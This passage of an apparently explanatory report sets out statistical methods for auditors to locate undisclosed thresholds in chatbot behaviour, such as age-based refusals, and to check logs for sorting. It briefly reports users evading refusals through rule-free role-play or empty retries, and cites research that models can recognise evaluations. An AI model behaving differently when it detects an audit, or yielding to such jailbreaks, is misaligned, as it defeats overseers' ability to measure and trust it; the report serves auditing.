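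Kowalska and colleagues applied LoTTA to the South African HIV data, where the official cutoff was a CD4 count of 350. They allowed any cutoff from 300 to 400. The most probable value was 355, with a 95 percent interval from 354 to 358, which excludes the official cutoff. Local linear fits also showed a larger jump in treatment at 355 (26 percentage points) than at 350 (19 points). When they kept only patients with counts from 200 to 500, the estimates fell to 19 points at 355 and 9 points at 350, and the interval for the jump at 350 included zero. Rounding might explain the shift, but they had no information about how clinics applied the rule. Auditors should expect similar discrepancies, since a company's software may apply a slightly different cutoff from the one the company publishes.

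In simulations with 500 observations, scores from −1 to 1 and a true cutoff of 0, the root mean squared error of the estimated cutoff depended on the jump in treatment and on whether the outcome also jumped.

| Jump in treatment | Outcome also jumps | Outcome does not jump |
|---|---|---|
| 55 points | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 30 points | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.11 |

The right-hand column is closer to most audits, because an auditor who records only refusals has no second curve to use in locating the cutoff. The intervals for the treatment's effect contained the true effect in 98 to 100 percent of these simulations, but that figure does not measure how often the intervals for the location contained the true cutoff.

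LoTTA's interval also depends on the assumption that a jump exists. Setting a minimum jump size makes the location identifiable but rules out a finding of no jump. Kowalska and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign if the estimated jump size clusters near the minimum. They also note that a steep rise can imitate a jump, and they assume that the curves on either side of the cutoff are not S-shaped. That assumption is defensible for a doctor's decision to prescribe a drug but harder to defend for a language model, given the irregular curves that Yang and Zhang found when they recast a simple random choice as a game.

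### Searching without choosing a behavior

An auditor who measures only refusals will miss a threshold at which the chatbot starts giving wrong answers or switches languages. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, avoid this by comparing everything a model might write. They borrowed the approach from physics, where researchers use it to find the temperatures at which a material changes state.

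At each point between two tested values of x, the method averages the model's distribution over possible texts across the L nearest values on the left, and does the same on the right. If p(t) and q(t) are the two resulting probabilities of a text t, the measure they mainly use equals

D = ½ Σ (p(t) − q(t))² / (p(t) + q(t))

where the sum runs over all texts. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. If the margarita chatbot always gave one fixed refusal or one fixed recipe, a fall in refusals from 94 to 10 percent would give D = 0.71. Peaks in D mark candidate thresholds. The number L works like a bandwidth, since a larger L averages out noise but blurs the location.

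Nobody can list all possible texts, so Arnold and colleagues estimate D from samples. They generate many short texts at each x and use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely each text would be at the other values of x. When a service does not report these probabilities, they suggest training a classifier to predict which side a text came from.

The first test used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with whole numbers in place of T. For Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat version of Llama 3 8B, D had a clear peak around 42. Models not trained to follow instructions showed no peak, which suggests that they did not compare the numbers.

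In the second test, the prompt was a bare number, and all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Pythia's tokenizer turns numbers in a range just below 2021 into one token and numbers from 2021 upward into two. Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenizers treat numbers differently, had no peak there. An auditor would be unlikely to think of testing 2021 as a threshold, and measures of refusals or accuracy would not apply because a bare number contains no question or request.

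A peak in D shows rapid change but not necessarily a jump. When Arnold and colleagues varied the temperature of a small Pythia model, they found one peak near 0.02 and another near 0.5, and they describe the second as more of a gradual crossover. When they varied the training step with L = 1, several peaks each came from a single checkpoint at which the model's output changed severely before returning almost to what it had been. They identified these outliers by comparing the checkpoints on either side of each peak, and a larger L averaged them out.

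The scan requires many samples. For the number prompts, Arnold and colleagues generated 10,280 texts of ten tokens at each value. At that rate, scanning ages 16 to 25 would take about 34 million texts by day, or 1.1 million by month. Arnold and colleagues report error bars but no test of how high the highest peak would be by chance, so an auditor would have to confirm each candidate with new samples. The scan also detects trivial changes. If the chatbot repeats the user's age in its reply, the text changes at every birthday, even if the chatbot treats the user no differently.

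Later work uses related comparisons for other purposes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) locates an abrupt change during the training of a 3.6-million-parameter model, partly by examining the distribution of its correct-word counts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) compares distributions of the first token to detect whether a provider has changed the model behind a service. Its test is most sensitive on prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely, because at low temperature a tiny change in the model changes the answer. A threshold that comes from low-temperature decoding lies at such a tie, so even a small update may move it.

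### Methods compared

Only the output scan and some of the change-point studies use evidence from language models. The others rely on data about people or on simulations.

| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting step, then a test on new data | Enough data for both stages | Returns a point even on a plain slope |
| Grid of candidates, as in Reese | A jump estimate at each candidate | Gives false alarms without a correction for the search |
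| Porter and Yu | Continuous outcomes and well-separated jumps | Theorem excludes refusals; a steep slope can pass for a jump |
| Change-point methods | Ordered data, often flat between breaks | Slopes produce false or misplaced breaks |
| LoRD3 | A smooth model that fits well away from jumps | A bend that the model misses looks like a jump |
| LoTTA | A curve that never changes direction and a minimum jump | Cannot conclude that there is no jump |
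| Output scan, as in Arnold and colleagues | Token probabilities or a classifier, and thousands of texts per value | Flags trivial and gradual changes; has no control for false alarms |

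## Is adaptive search better when the auditor can query the system freely?

Researchers usually apply regression discontinuity to data that they cannot collect again. Card and colleagues, for example, could not gather new data from 1970s Chicago. An auditor who can send requests to a chatbot has an advantage, because they can choose the age stated in each request after seeing the previous reply. For a single sharp threshold, this can cut the number of requests from thousands to a few dozen.

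### Bisection

Suppose the margarita chatbot refuses every request below some age and answers every request above it, and the auditor knows the threshold lies within a range of 1,024 days, a little under three years. The auditor sends a request with the age in the middle of the range. A refusal means the threshold is in the older half, and a recipe means it is in the younger half. The auditor then tests the middle of that half, and so on. This method, called *bisection*, narrows the range to a single day in ten replies, because 2^10 = 1,024. An evenly spaced grid would need 1,023 requests for the same precision.

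Castro and Nowak compare grid search with bisection in *Active Sensing and Learning*. On a range of length 1 with no noise, the largest possible error after n requests is 1/(2(n + 1)) for the grid and 2^−(n+1) for bisection.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes using bisection to find the point at which a language model switches from choosing a smaller sum of money now to choosing a larger sum later. For each of 27 combinations of immediate sum and delay, the search varies the larger sum for up to 20 steps. If the model still takes the immediate sum when the delayed one is 20 times as large, the researchers record "no boundary found". An auditor should also allow for a missing boundary by first checking that the two ends of the range give different answers, since otherwise bisection has nothing to narrow down.

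### Noisy replies

Now suppose that the chatbot refuses 90 percent of requests below the threshold and 10 percent above it. A single misleading reply makes plain bisection permanently discard the half that contains the threshold. The chance that none of the ten replies is misleading is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The chance is the same if refusals instead rise from 10 to 90 percent at the threshold.

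A simple remedy is to repeat the request at each age until one kind of reply leads the other by three. The chance of a wrong decision at any one age is then 1/(1 + 9³), or about 0.14 percent. Each decision takes 3.7 requests on average, so the whole search takes about 37 and finds the right day 98.6 percent of the time.

*Probabilistic bisection* uses every reply without ever discarding part of the range:

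1. Start with equal probability on every possible location of the threshold.
2. Send a request at the median, the age with half of the probability on each side.
3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If a reply is misleading with probability p, multiply the probabilities on the side it points to by 2(1 − p) and those on the other side by 2p.
4. Repeat, and report the final median.

For example, suppose the search range is 18 to 26 and the true threshold is 21. The first request states an age of 22, and the chatbot refuses, even though 22 is above the threshold. The probability that the threshold is above 22 is now 90 percent, so the next request states an age of about 23 years and 9 months. If the chatbot correctly gives a recipe for this request and the next two, the search recovers from the wrong reply, and the fifth request states an age of about 21 years and 5 months.

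This method works well in practice but is hard to analyze. Burnashev and Zigangirov found a variant in 1974 that allows a proof. It divides the range into small bins and updates more cautiously, as if replies were less reliable than they are. According to Castro and Nowak, the chance that its error exceeds Δ after n requests is at most

((1 − Δ)/Δ) · (½ + √(p(1 − p)))^n

With p = 0.1, the second factor is 0.8^n, so 45 requests keep the error to at most 1/1024 of the range with 95 percent confidence.

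A different formula applies if the auditor can stop early. As Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, relay it, Burnashev and Zigangirov's method finds the right one of N positions, with a chance of failure δ, in an average of

[log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)] / C

requests. Here C = 1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the most information, in bits, that one reply can carry about the location. With p = 0.1, C is 0.53 bits, and the formula gives 33 requests for 1,024 positions and a 5 percent chance of failure.

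| Method | Requests | Chance of finding the right day |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection, one request per age | 10 | 35% |
| Bisection, repeating until one reply leads by three | 37 on average | 98.6% |
| Burnashev and Zigangirov | 33 on average | 95% |
| Even grid, one request per age | 1,023 | 64% |
| Even grid, three requests per age | 3,069 | 93% |

The grid rows assume that the auditor knows the two refusal rates, and they count a tie for the best location as a failure. For the same 98.6 percent, Burnashev and Zigangirov's formula gives about 36 requests, so the simple rule does almost as well. Smaller jumps require far more requests. If refusals fall only from 60 to 40 percent, the formula gives about 513 instead of 33.

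All these figures treat the replies as independent. At temperature 0, repeating a request normally returns the same reply, so repetition will not correct an odd reply to a particular date of birth. Varying the wording gives new replies, but different wordings may have different thresholds, and a search that mixes them may settle on an age that is not the threshold for any of them. It is better to run a separate search for each wording, which also shows how much the threshold varies among them. At 37 requests per search, 20 wordings take about 740 requests.

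### Adaptive search helps less on a slope

Burnashev and Zigangirov assumed that replies are equally reliable at every age. This assumption fits a refusal rate that jumps from one flat level to another. If the rate changes gradually, replies become less informative as the search narrows, because near the middle of the slope a refusal is about as likely as a recipe.

Karp and Kleinberg (2007) proposed a model that allows for this. It assumes only that the probability never falls as x rises (or never rises, for refusals that fall with age). The goal is to find a value of x where the probability is within ε of a target, such as 50 percent. The number of requests grows as 1/ε², so finding an age at which the refusal rate is within 1 point of the target takes about 100 times as many requests as finding one within 10 points. Gretta and Price found that Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms need more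 samples than simple repetition for any number of positions that would occur in practice. Their own algorithm needed fewer samples than repetition in simulations with at least 1,000 positions and ε = 0.1. With a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples as their algorithm.

*Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, by Castro and Nowak, shows how the benefit of choosing x adaptively depends on the shape of the curve near the 50 percent point. Its results are about errors in predicting yes-or-no labels, but they imply these rates for the error in estimating where the crossing is when little else is known about the curve.

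| Curve at the crossing | x fixed in advance | x chosen adaptively |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps across 50% | 1/n | Shrinks exponentially |
| Crosses 50% at a steady slope | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| Flattens out as it crosses 50% | n^(−1/5) | n^(−1/4) |

The last row is for a curve whose distance from 50 percent grows with the square of the distance from the crossing. On a steady slope, making 100 times as many requests reduces the error by a factor of 10 with adaptive search and 4.6 without it. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the gain for a jump. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve of this gradual kind to GPT-4o's decisions to decline questions.

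### Searching in two batches

Sending one request at a time is slow. The later requests also all lie near the suspected threshold, so if the company updates the chatbot halfway through, the auditor can't separate the effect of age from the effect of the update.

Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis (2009), in *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling*, offer a compromise for when the number of observations, n, is fixed. They had in mind systems such as communication networks, where average delay can jump once load passes a certain level and each measurement requires a long simulation. Their method spreads a first batch of observations evenly over the whole range, estimates the threshold by least squares, and spreads a second batch over a narrow window around the estimate. This reduces the location error from order 1/n, when all the points are chosen in advance, to order 1/n^(1+γ), where γ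 is between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the window narrows as the first batch grows.

Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 and the auditor has 400 requests. If the auditor spaces them evenly in a single grid, they are 0.0025 apart. If the auditor instead sends two batches of 200 and confines the second to a window 0.1 wide, the requests in the second batch are 0.0005 apart, which is five times finer for the same total number of requests. The auditor can send each batch all at once and in random order.

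If the window misses the threshold, the whole second batch falls on one flat stretch. As *M-estimation in multistage sampling procedures* (2014) points out, such data contain no information about where the threshold is. An auditor who sees the same refusal rate throughout the window should widen the window instead of reporting the best-fitting point inside it.

### Methods from psychology

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in measuring the faintest light or sound a person can detect, because people's answers are noisy and sessions have to be short. One method they use is the *staircase*, in which the experimenter makes the stimulus weaker after a correct answer and stronger after a wrong one. An auditor could similarly lower the stated age after each recipe and raise it after each refusal. The age would then hover around the point where refusals and recipes are equally likely.

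*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) covers staircases that settle at other rates. If the auditor raises the age only after two refusals in a row and lowers it after any recipe, the staircase settles at a refusal rate of 71 percent, where the chance of two refusals in a row is one half. The mirror image of this rule settles at 29 percent. Running both is a quick way to check how sharp the threshold is. Both staircases hover around the same age if the refusal rate drops suddenly from 90 to 10 percent, but they settle at different ages if it declines gradually.

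Bayesian procedures assume an S-shaped response curve with an unknown center and often an unknown steepness. After each answer, some of them choose the stimulus expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these procedures with the traditional method of testing a fixed set of levels, using simulated participants with 60 to 120 trials each. When performance never declined as the stimulus got stronger, the best two procedures were 3.6 times as precise as the traditional method at 120 trials.

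The results were very different when performance rose and then fell, as it does in depth perception, where people fail if the difference between the two eyes' images is too small or too large. Every method that assumed a steady rise gave a typical error of more than 4,000 percent, and extra trials barely helped. When Chopin and colleagues allowed for a fall, the typical error dropped below 5 percent. When there was no fall, allowing for one did not make the best two procedures perform worse at 120 trials.

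They also simulated participants who answered at random, the equivalent of a chatbot with no threshold. When the curve was allowed to fall, the fixed levels gave a measurable threshold for more than half of these participants. The best two procedures gave one for about 4 percent at 60 trials and about 0.15 percent at 120.

Researchers have applied some of these methods to language models. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to models' answers about whether they can see a pattern at different contrast levels, and takes the 50 percent point as the threshold. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), each question depends on the model's earlier answers, and the test stops when the estimate of the model's ability is precise enough.

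Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, search for prompts that a given model passes about half the time, including prompts that test for needless refusals. Their program adds complications to plain requests and favors those that have brought the pass rate close to 50 percent. They set the difficulty scale with 40 replies per prompt from each of nine reference models. An auditor without a natural running variable could use this scale. But they fit the same logistic curve to every model, and it always takes about 4.4 units of difficulty to go from 10 to 90 percent, so the fitted curve can't show a jump even if the model has one.

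### Where bisection fails

Bisection relies on the response curve crossing the target only once. An auditor who doesn't know where the curve crosses usually doesn't know whether it crosses only once.

*The jump may not cross the target rate.* Suppose the refusal rate falls from 40 to 5 percent at age 21. The system gives the recipe more often than not at every age, so a search for the age with a 50 percent refusal rate drifts toward the youngest age in the range. To find the jump, the auditor has to target a rate between 5 and 40 percent, which requires first measuring the refusal rates on both sides.

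Bisection can mislead an auditor when a system has several thresholds. If a chatbot refuses 90 percent of requests from users under 18, 50 percent from users aged 18 to 21 and 10 percent from users over 21, each request in the middle group is equally likely to be refused or answered, so the search can stop anywhere in that range. If refusals instead switch off at 18, on at 20 and off again at 21, bisection finds one of the three thresholds and does not reveal the other two.

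*The behavior rises and then falls.* A staircase that starts on the wrong side of the peak moves away from the threshold with each reply.

*The odd behavior is confined to a narrow band.* Suppose the chatbot refuses users only if their stated age falls within one particular stretch of 30 days. The two ends of the range agree, so the auditor may conclude that there is no threshold. Replies from outside the band contain no hint of where it is, so the auditor has to keep trying new ages until one falls inside. Graf and Thuot (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback*, show that detecting such a band takes on the order of

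1/(s·Δ²)

requests, where s is the band's share of the range and Δ is the size of the jump. For 30 days out of nine years and a jump of 80 points, that is about 170 requests, before constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the width of the band doubles the cost. They also prove that, in the worst case, no adaptive method can do much better. Adaptive search makes it cheap to find the edges of a band, but only after something else has found the band.

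*The change is gradual.* Bisection returns an age whether the curve jumps or slopes, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

### A mixed procedure

Graf and Thuot avoid most of these failures by first detecting changes and then locating them. Their algorithm compares points on increasingly fine grids to find intervals where the average changes. It estimates the size of each change, then narrows each interval with a bisection method that can backtrack after a mistake, taken from Lazzaro and Pike-Burke's *Fixed-Budget Change Point Identification in Piecewise Constant Bandits* (2025). It then takes new samples just below and just above each estimated location. If any location fails this check, the algorithm doubles its budget and starts again. The check is necessary because many small changes, or a slope, can also add up to a large difference between the ends of an interval.

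They tested the algorithm only on simulated data with flat stretches between the jumps. For ages 16 to 25 and the same refusal rates of 90 and 10 percent, an auditor of the margarita chatbot could adapt the algorithm as follows.

1. **Coarse grid.** Test one age every 30 days, or 110 ages, with the same five wordings at each. This takes 550 requests. Mark every gap where the majority reply changes.
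2. **Recheck.** Send 20 new requests at each end of a marked gap. By chance, about one of the 110 ages will have a misleading majority, and this step removes most such false alarms.
3. **Refine.** Bisect the gap, repeating each age until one reply leads by three. Five steps narrow 30 days to one and take about 19 requests.
4. **Confirm.** Write new prompts and send 200 with a stated age just below the estimated threshold and 200 just above it. If the rates are 90 and 10 percent, the estimated jump is 80 points, give or take 6.
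5. **Fit.** Spread another 400 requests over the 60 days on each side, in random order, and estimate the jump with the local linear fit.

For one threshold, this takes about 1,400 requests, including 19 for bisection. Testing every day in the nine years three times would take almost 10,000. However, the grid can miss narrow bands. A 30-day band always contains a tested age, but a 10-day band contains one only a third of the time. Five requests per age are also too few to detect weak effects reliably. If the chatbot refused 40 percent of requests inside a band and 10 percent outside it, a tested age in the band would show a majority of refusals only about 32 percent of the time.

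The last two steps also show whether the change is gradual. If refusals differ greatly between the ends of the 30-day gap but hardly at all between neighboring days, it is, and the auditor should report its width. With several thresholds, the auditor repeats steps 2 to 5 for each marked gap. *Fixed-Confidence Multiple Change Point Identification Under Bandit Feedback* (Lazzaro and Pike-Burke, 2025) shows that the best strategy concentrates requests right next to each threshold, with more of them where the jump is smaller.

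### What remains for regression discontinuity

Bisection locates a threshold but does not measure the jump. The replies it collects are a poor basis for estimating the jump because they also determined when the search stopped. If the auditor stops at a lead of three, the first three replies at an age with a true refusal rate of 90 percent will all be refusals 73 percent of the time, and the auditor would then record a rate of 100 percent. To get an unbiased estimate with a valid interval, the auditor needs data that were not used in the search, and can analyze them with regression discontinuity methods.

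The methods for undisclosed thresholds are also useful when the auditor can't choose requests one by one. A company may limit the number of requests, close accounts that send hundreds of nearly identical ones, or agree to run only a single batch. The auditor then has to choose all the ages in advance and use those methods to search the results.

Adaptive search can also test only the current system, and only with requests that the auditor thinks to send. If an auditor wants to know how a chatbot treated its users last year, and the company has since replaced the model, the only evidence is in the logs.

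## What can logs of deployed systems show, and what do manipulation tests check?

Logs cover versions of a system that no longer run, but users chose the values of x, so the users on one side of a threshold may differ from those on the other. Manipulation tests check for one sign of this, an unexpected surplus of observations on one side of the threshold.

### Facebook's moderation cutoffs

In 2022, Facebook used a classifier to score comments from 0 to 1 according to how likely they were to break its rules against violence and incitement. Above one cutoff, Facebook hid a comment from everyone who kept the default settings. Above a higher cutoff, it deleted the comment and warned the writer. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used these cutoffs to measure how moderation changes what people write next.

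The researchers had 412 million public comments that adult American users wrote in English from June to August 2022. In each thread, they took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff, then counted the later comments and how many of them Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each user over the next 7 to 28 days. The design is fuzzy because other users can report a comment that scores below the cutoff, and other systems can exempt one that scores above it. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behavior by the jump in the probability of deletion.

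| Outcome after a deletion | Average just below the cutoff | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments hidden or deleted later, short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| All later comments, short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Comments hidden or deleted within 7 days, first offenders | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| All comments within 7 days, first offenders | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |

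In short threads, which had at most 20 comments before the deletion, rule-breaking also fell among people other than the writer of the deleted comment. Deletion had no detectable effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no detectable effect in any group.

Over 28 days, first offenders still had fewer comments hidden or deleted, but their total number of comments fell by only 2.0, which was no longer significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion discourages people from breaking the rules without discouraging them from commenting. The effect on rule-breaking is well supported. It is less certain that commenting is unaffected, because the 28-day interval for total comments (−10.1 to 6.1) includes a fall larger than the one in the first week.

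The estimates also apply only at the two cutoffs, and hiding might have a larger effect at another score. Comments just below the deletion cutoff were usually hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding. It may therefore understate the effect of deleting a comment that would otherwise have stayed visible.

The study measures how people respond to an AI system. An auditor would be more interested in the jump in the probability of deletion, which the researchers divided by, because it describes what the system itself does at each score. Estimating that jump requires the scores, which companies rarely give to outsiders. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. Wikipedia is more open, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study that used a sharp design to examine Wikipedia's automated flagging of edits. That study found that flagging made the treatment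 of editors fairer, and later work found that the effects differed among language editions.

### Refusals decided by chance

No comparable study of a language model has been found so far. Yang and Zhang, Kumaran and colleagues, and Arnold and colleagues all measured how a model's behavior changes along a numeric input, but none estimated a jump with local linear fits and then ran the usual checks.

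Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses chatbot logs to study a related question, whether users leave after a refusal, without regression discontinuity. Users who get refusals tend to send riskier prompts than other users, so a plain comparison would be misleading. But because replies are partly random, a model sometimes refuses a prompt in one conversation and answers the same prompt in another. In one log, a request for an episode of a cartoon series appeared ten times, word for word. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and wrote a synopsis once.

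Exact repeats are uncommon, so Kireyev also estimated each prompt's chance of refusal from its text and a moderation score, and used these estimates to make the refused and answered conversations comparable. The data came from two public collections of chatbot logs and covered 15 models. Some models appear in more than one set of logs, and 13 combinations of model and log gave precise enough results. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. For Koala-13b, an open model, the adjustment reduced the gap between refused and answered users from 21 points to 3.

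RAW works only on prompts that the model might either refuse or answer. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 percent of the risky prompts, and nearly half of those prompts had an estimated chance of refusal above 90 percent, so there were too few comparable answers. A chatbot that always refuses below age 21 and always answers above it is therefore useless for RAW, though ideal for regression discontinuity. RAW also requires that the text and the moderation score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step, whereas regression discontinuity allows for unrecorded factors as long as they don't jump at the cutoff.

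Kireyev also reports refusal rates from the same logs for ten bands of the moderation score, which give a crude response curve. In the top band, which starts at 0.571, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11 percent of prompts, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 42 percent, and the January 2024 version refused 26 percent. That band covers more than 40 percent of the scale, so the figures can't show whether refusals jump at some score. An auditor with the logs could use much narrower bands.

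Logs also contain many conversations from the same people, which can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to make users 8.2 points more likely to continue, with an interval from 6.0 to 10.3. When Kireyev allowed for repeated users, the interval widened to between −5.9 and 22.2. An auditor who runs regression discontinuity on logs should therefore cluster by user.

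### How a manipulation test works

If people can choose their side of a cutoff, too many observations will lie on the side they prefer. The simplest test compares the number of observations on each side near the cutoff. In the Turkish mayoral elections, 100 races ended within two points of a tie, and the Islamic party won 53 of them. Coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 62 percent of the time, so these counts don't suggest that anyone could fix a close race.

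Counting is less useful when observations become steadily rarer along x. Most comments are harmless, so there are probably fewer of them at each higher abuse score, and a cutoff will have fewer comments just above it than just below it even if nobody manipulates anything. Justin McCrary's test, published in 2008, allows for such a slope:

1. Divide x into narrow bins, with no bin straddling the cutoff c, and count the observations in each.
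2. Treat each bin as one data point, with its midpoint as x and its count, rescaled to a density, as the outcome.
3. Fit a local line to the bins on each side of c, as in the local linear estimator.
4. Read off the heights of the two lines at c, f₋ and f₊, and calculate θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋.
5. Divide θ by its standard error. A ratio beyond about 2 in either direction suggests a break.

With triangular weights, n observations and bandwidth h, the standard error is approximately

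√[ (24/5) · (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (n·h) ]

For 10,000 comments spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1, with a bandwidth of 0.05, the standard error of the log difference in density is 0.14. One side of the cutoff would need about 31 percent more comments than the other for the test to detect a break. With a million comments, 3 percent more would be enough. The test can therefore miss a good deal of sorting in a small log and detect breaks too small to matter in a very large one.

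Matias Cattaneo, Michael Jansson and Xinwei Ma later developed a test that needs no bins, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a bin width. For each observation, the analyst calculates the share of all observations at or below its value of x. These shares form a rising curve when plotted against x, and the curve's slope is the density. The analyst fits one smooth curve to the shares just below c and another to those just above, then tests whether the two slopes differ at c. This test tends to detect breaks more reliably than one that uses bins.

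Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran McCrary's test and found no significant break. They had not expected one, because Facebook's users could not see their scores before posting.

### Equal counts can mislead

McCrary, quoted by Porter and Yu, warned that without further assumptions, a continuous density is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

Passing a manipulation test is not sufficient to rule out sorting, because people can sort in both directions. Suppose 100 seventeen-year-olds tell a chatbot that they are eighteen to avoid its teen version, while 100 parents and journalists claim to be seventeen to see what the teen version does. The counts on each side of 18 don't change, so a manipulation test won't detect the sorting. But the users who say they are seventeen now include 100 adults, whose requests may be very different from a teenager's.

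A regression discontinuity design can be valid without a continuous density at the cutoff, because counts can jump for reasons unrelated to the people involved. A company might store every comment that scores above its cutoff and a random tenth of the rest. The density of stored comments then jumps tenfold at the cutoff, but the sampling doesn't make the comments just above and just below it any less similar.

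The manipulation test is most informative when everyone who manipulates x wants to be on the same side of the threshold. That is plausible for an abuse score, since few people want their comments deleted, but it is less plausible for a stated age.

When nobody has disclosed the cutoff, the auditor doesn't know where to run the manipulation test. Porter and Yu solve this by reusing their test for a jump at an unknown point. They divide the range of x into narrow bins, then use each bin's midpoint in place of x and the bin's rescaled count in place of the outcome. A jump in the density suggests people can choose their exact value of x. A kink suggests they can influence x but not control it, which by itself does not invalidate the comparison.

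In an audit, such a break can be useful evidence. If comments pile up just below an abuse score of 0.80, writers may have found an unpublished cutoff there by trial and error. The auditor can then check whether deletions jump at the same score.

### Heaps at round numbers

Observations can also pile up at a value because people like round numbers. Martinenghi (2026), in *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes*, found such a pile while studying people charged with serious crimes in New South Wales, Australia. To qualify for a free lawyer, applicants needed a net assessable income below 400 Australian dollars a week, although officials could make exceptions. This looked like a good fuzzy design because applicants had to document their incomes and Martinenghi thought manipulation unlikely.

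The density test nevertheless found an abnormal concentration of applicants at exactly 400 dollars. There were also concentrations at every other multiple of 50, which suggests rounding, but the one at 400 was more pronounced. The records could not show whether officials rounded incomes both up and down, or whether the rounding was related to who got a lawyer.

One remedy is a "donut", in which the analyst drops the observations nearest the cutoff and extends the fitted lines across the gap. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve where there are no data. In this case, few applicants were near 400 dollars, and a donut would have left even fewer. Martinenghi abandoned the design and used machine learning to predict officials' decisions from more than 70 items on the application form. That method, like RAW, works only if the records include everything that matters. This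 assumption is easier to defend for officials who decide from a form than for a language model, whose logs may leave out its hidden instructions or the user's earlier conversations.

Users of AI systems also produce heaps. They ask for 500 words, give their income as 400 dollars and state their age in whole years. People who invent a date of birth may choose January 1, so those who pick the same year all cross an age cutoff on the same New Year's Day. Heaps at many round values probably reflect habit if the cutoff does not stand out. If the heap at the cutoff is clearly larger than those at other equally round values, the auditor needs to explain it before relying on the estimate.

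### Rewording after a refusal

People often try again after a refusal. Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after being refused. Of the messages with text, 58 percent repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20 percent tried to get around the refusal, for instance by asking the AI to play a character with no rules. Only 6.5 percent of messages sent after an answer used such tactics. These figures leave out users who gave up, so they don't measure the share of all refused users who tried again.

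Rewording can move requests across a cutoff. For example, a site might delete comments that score above 0.80. In one week, 1,000 comments score between 0.78 and 0.80, and 1,000 more score between 0.80 and 0.82. The writers of 300 deleted comments then tone them down just enough to get through. The size of the resulting imbalance between the two ranges depends on whether the site stores the original comments as well as the revised ones.

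| What the log keeps | Just below 0.80 | Just above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts only | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every attempt | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Last version only | 1,300 | 700 |

In the last row, sorting can make deletion appear to prevent about two thirds of later violations when it prevents none. Suppose 300 of the original 1,000 writers on each side of the cutoff are persistent and later break the rules once each, while the rest break them 0.2 times on average. If all the persistent writers above the cutoff reword their comments and so move below it, the average number of later violations is 0.57 just below the cutoff and 0.20 just above it.

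Sorting matters less to an auditor who only wants to know whether the site deletes comments above 0.80. If the site decides by score alone, the probability of deletion jumps at 0.80 regardless of who wrote the comments. Sorting is still a problem if the system also responds to something that differs between persistent users and others, such as their wording or record.

Using only first attempts removes the sorting within a conversation, but not the effect of what users learned from earlier conversations. It also avoids underestimating how often the model refuses, as an auditor would by keeping only the last reply in each conversation. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo logs, 41 percent of the messages sent after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused.

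### When the auditor chooses the inputs

In an experiment, the auditor decides how many requests to send at each value of x. If the auditor sends 200 requests with a stated age just below 21 and 200 just above, the counts are equal by design, so the auditor can't learn anything about the chatbot from a manipulation test.

The number of usable replies is more informative. Suppose 198 of the 200 requests just below 21 produce a reply, but only 150 of the 200 just above do, because the rest time out or a filter blocks them. If the chatbot refuses 20 of those 150 requests, the refusal rate among the replies is 13 percent. Counting the 50 missing replies as refusals would raise it to 35 percent. The auditor should report missing replies as a separate outcome and test whether their rate jumps at the threshold.

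Replies can also be lost during grading. Kireyev used an OpenAI model to label refusals, but OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the conversations, so a second model labeled them. Without the second model, the data would have lacked those conversations, which are probably among the most important in a study of refusals.

A manipulation test also can't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects an audit, because the test only counts inputs, which the auditor chose. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though less well than people could. Newer models may be better at this. A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily change its behavior during one, but an audit that sends hundreds of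 near-identical requests with neighboring birthdays would be easy to detect.

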